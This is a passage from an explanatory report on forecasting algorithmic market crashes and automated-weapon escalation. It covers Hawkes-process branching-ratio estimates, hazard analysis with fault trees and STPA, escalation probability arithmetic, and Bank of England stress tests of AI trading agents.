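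Later studies let the background rate vary. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, strongly rejected the hypothesis that *n* is 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that assuming a constant background rate has little effect on estimates over periods of up to two hours, but can add as much as 0.3 to *n* over several days. If the true value is 0.65, an error of 0.3 raises the forecast from about 3 events per shock to 20. Sornette co-wrote all of these replies, so they are not fully independent. The other side is also cautious. According to *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), a value of 1 is meaningful only if the Hawkes model describes markets exactly. *Packets, Transactions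 and Queues* (2026) treats an estimate of 1 as a sign of a faulty model or changing conditions rather than of a market at the point of instability.

The data can also inflate the estimate of *n*. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examines eight heavily traded American stocks, using a feed that combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. Suppose the best price is $20.01 for buyers and $20.00 for sellers, and both rise by a cent. The two changes usually come from different exchanges and appear in the feed about half a millisecond apart. The midpoint therefore rises by half a cent twice, and the model treats the second rise as a result of the first. About half of the recorded changes in such stocks come from brief delays like this one. By Lee's calculation, the raw estimate of *n* is roughly 0.5 plus half the true value, so it would be about 0.5 even if no price change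 ever triggered another. This error doesn't explain the dispute about the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

Another limit would remain even with better data. In *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, Herrera-Marín (2026) proved that very slow triggering and outside shocks leave almost the same trace in a finite record. Halving an estimate's error normally takes four times as much data. If influence fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues measured over long periods, Herrera-Marín's formula implies that halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much, and few markets stay the same for long enough to provide it.

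Estimating a single value of *n* may also be misleading. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a process in which *n* was 0.65 except during a short episode when it was 1.35. The average over time was 0.79, but the usual method, which rules out values above 1, typically gave 0.96. Someone relying on that estimate would conclude that the system was always close to instability, when it was stable most of the time and briefly unstable, a pattern that fits a flash crash better. Sornette's alternative method can detect such an episode, but only with enough events from the episode itself, so it is better at recognising instability that has already started than at forecasting it.

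### A possible early warning

Filimonov and Sornette hoped *n* could help forecast crashes, and looked at how it behaved in two sharp falls. On 27 April 2010 the E-mini dropped after a credit-rating agency downgraded Greek debt, and *n* stayed in its normal range. On 6 May *n* reached 0.95 at the worst of the flash crash, compared with an earlier average of 0.72. It was already above its 95th percentile at about 2:30 p.m., around the time Waddell & Reed's sale began.

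This is good evidence that the two falls had different causes, but weak evidence that the readings can give early warning of a crash. By definition, readings above the 95th percentile occur 5 per cent of the time. A trading day has about 80 readings, one every five minutes, so about four would set off the alarm on an average day. Comparing two days can't show how often such an alarm comes before a crash.

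*Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports that, in a market for electricity traded on the day of delivery, the equivalent of *n* was close to 1 in both calm and stressed periods, with a difference of only 0.0025. A high value in that market is therefore little help in predicting trouble. The simple version of the model also counts every price change equally, whatever its direction or size, so even a perfect estimate of *n* would not show how much money investors were about to lose.

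### Looking for dangerous instructions

Hazard analysis starts from an accident that engineers want to prevent and works back to what could cause it. One common method, the fault tree, dates from the early 1960s, when engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to study the launch controls of American nuclear missiles. The accident goes at the top of the tree, and each branch below it is a failure that could contribute to it, either alone or only in combination with others.

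A fault tree for Knight's router might put "unwanted orders flood the market" at the top, which happens only if old code runs on a live server and no limit stops the orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technician misses a server in 1 update out of 100, a colleague fails to notice 1 time in 10, and the limit fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 per update. Knight's limit could not stop orders, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and Knight could have used the tree to see where it most needed a safeguard.

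The assumption that failures are independent is often the weak point of such a calculation. For example, multiplying the error rates of two Patriot batteries that share software would greatly understate the chance that both err together. A fault tree is also of little use when every part works, as most of the programs in the flash crash appear to have done.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents of this kind. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions, and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask when it would be unsafe, even if every part is working, and then look for reasons the system might give it then. The table applies the method to the instruction "sell more" in Waddell & Reed's program.

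| How an instruction can be unsafe | In Waddell & Reed's program | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it when needed | Not a danger for the market here, since delaying the sale would mainly have left the company unprotected | Set a deadline, so that caution doesn't leave the company exposed |
| The system gives it in the wrong conditions | The program sells more because volume is high, though much of the volume is other programs trading with each other | Check how many offers to buy are waiting, as well as volume |
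| The timing is wrong | The program relies on the last minute's volume after buyers have left | Use current information, and wait if it is out of date |
| It lasts too long | The program keeps selling as the price collapses | Pause after a large fall, and limit sales per hour |

Someone could have drawn up this table in 2009 without knowing anything about hot-potato trading, just by asking when heavy volume might not mean plenty of buyers. This is an advantage over a simulation, which needs rules for all the other traders. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely or how large a crash would be, and the right questions are easier to spot after the crash.

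A diagram can also mislead a firm if it covers only the firm's own program. A market maker's analysts would probably conclude that buying is unsafe when prices look wrong, and set the program to pause. An exchange or regulator would have to put all the firms' rules on one diagram to find the danger of many firms pausing at once, as happened in 2010.

### Guessing the odds of a war

Nobody has observed a flash war, so estimates of its likelihood depend on guesses about how likely each encounter between automated forces is to escalate. If the chance of escalation is *p* in each of *N* independent encounters, the chance of at least one escalation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 1,000 encounters is about 63 per cent.

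| Chance per encounter | Chance of at least one escalation in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 per cent | More than 99.9 per cent |

The answer can be reassuring or alarming depending on which row is chosen, and a record without escalations does little to narrow the choice. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without an escalation. A thousand safe encounters are therefore weak evidence against any rate below about 0.3 per cent, and at that rate the next thousand would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one escalation.

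The assumption of independence matters as much as the rate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that two countries' weapons have a dangerous combination of rules. If they do, each encounter has a 1 per cent chance of escalating, and otherwise none can escalate. The average rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one escalation in 1,000 encounters is about 10 per cent, not 63. If the dangerous combination exists, escalation is almost certain over that many encounters. One incident can also make another more likely. If a clash leads both sides to put their weapons on higher alert, a rate measured in calm times will be too low for the next encounter.

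In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study how smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers as AI becomes more capable. One of their models multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share that leaders fail to de-escalate. Their subject is broader than narrow weapons, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

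The paper doesn't put numbers on these steps, but invented ones show how much the estimated chance of a great-power war depends on them. If 5 per cent of smaller wars draw in great powers, 10 per cent of those escalate and leaders fail to stop 10 per cent of the escalations, each smaller war has a 0.05 per cent chance of becoming a great-power war. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024. If they were independent, the chance of at least one great-power war would be about 3 per cent. But if each of the three shares could be half or twice as large, that chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 22 per cent.

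Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they judge whether AI would raise or lower each factor, but not by how much, and that they don't model interactions between the routes to war. They say their method understates the total risk if the routes reinforce each other. It may also count a cause more than once if that cause drives several routes.

They also argue that the Cold War passed without a great-power war because of crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded, not because the risk was low. That management depended partly on leaders having hours to decide. If automated weapons remove those hours, the Cold War record becomes a poor guide to the failure rate in the last step, and an increase in that rate alone from 10 to 20 per cent would double the result.

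A single overall probability is therefore of little use here. The breakdown is more useful for comparing remedies because it shows that better crisis communication could reduce the risk even if governments can't prevent smaller wars.

### Testing the whole financial system

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank could survive a given shock. A system-wide exercise also examines what happens when many firms respond to the shock at once. In the Bank of England's first exercise of this kind, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described how they would react to an invented market crisis. The Bank combined their answers, worked out the effects on markets and went back to the firms for a second round. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not expect to make.

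Examining one firm would not reveal a mismatch like that. But firms in such an exercise have weeks to consider their answers, while a trading program reacts in a fraction of a second. Managers may also not know what their own software would do, and they have some reason to reassure the regulator.

In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI and accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden wrote that the Bank was already analysing possible effects of AI on the economy and markets so that its wider stress tests, including the system-wide exercises, covered them. The Bank was also working to include AI in tests of cyberattacks and operational failures.

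The Bank also planned to work with other countries' authorities to simulate AI trading agents, which presumably became Project Logos. According to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026), the tests will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. Breeden adds that the tests could explore whether changing the agents' objective functions would help, for example so that they consider public policy as well as profit.

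These agents are more general than the programs behind past crashes, but the method would suit simple programs even better. A regulator can run a program thousands of times instead of asking its owner what it would do. The tests should look for all correlated behaviour, not just herding. The results will also depend on which agents the authorities include, since simulating publicly available models may reveal little about the private software that firms use.

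### Fragility, timing and size

Fragility is the easiest thing to forecast, if someone has the data. The simulation by Paulin and colleagues can show that ten sellers following a certain rule are more dangerous than one, though it can't give the probability of a crash next month. Comparisons like this are also less sensitive to errors in the model, because many of the errors affect both sides.

The timing of such events is much harder to predict. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a count of 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices that lasted less than 1.5 seconds between 2006 and 2011. That is about 12 per trading day, so their average frequency is fairly predictable. But in the paper's model, traders may not know that a crash is coming even just before it starts. A reliable public warning would also change what it predicted, because investors would sell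 as soon as they heard it.

Models can forecast the size of some parts of a crash better than others. Regulators can use the formula for leveraged funds to calculate, a day ahead, how much those funds must sell after a 5 per cent fall. How far those sales push the price down depends on who is still willing to buy, which can change within seconds. Self-exciting models don't solve this problem, because raising *n* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected number of events, and researchers disagree about *n* by far more than 0.05.

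Paulin and colleagues also measured how quickly crashes spread between assets in their simulation, and their results suggest that taking precautions may work better than reacting to a crash.

Even fragility is hard to measure with weapons, because no army will give a rival its engagement rules. But an army can simulate its own weapons against thousands of guesses about the rival's weapons, and look for rules that lead to escalation in most of the simulations. In the invented border incident, this test would probably have identified the rules for returning fire, because they are dangerous against almost any opponent with similar rules.
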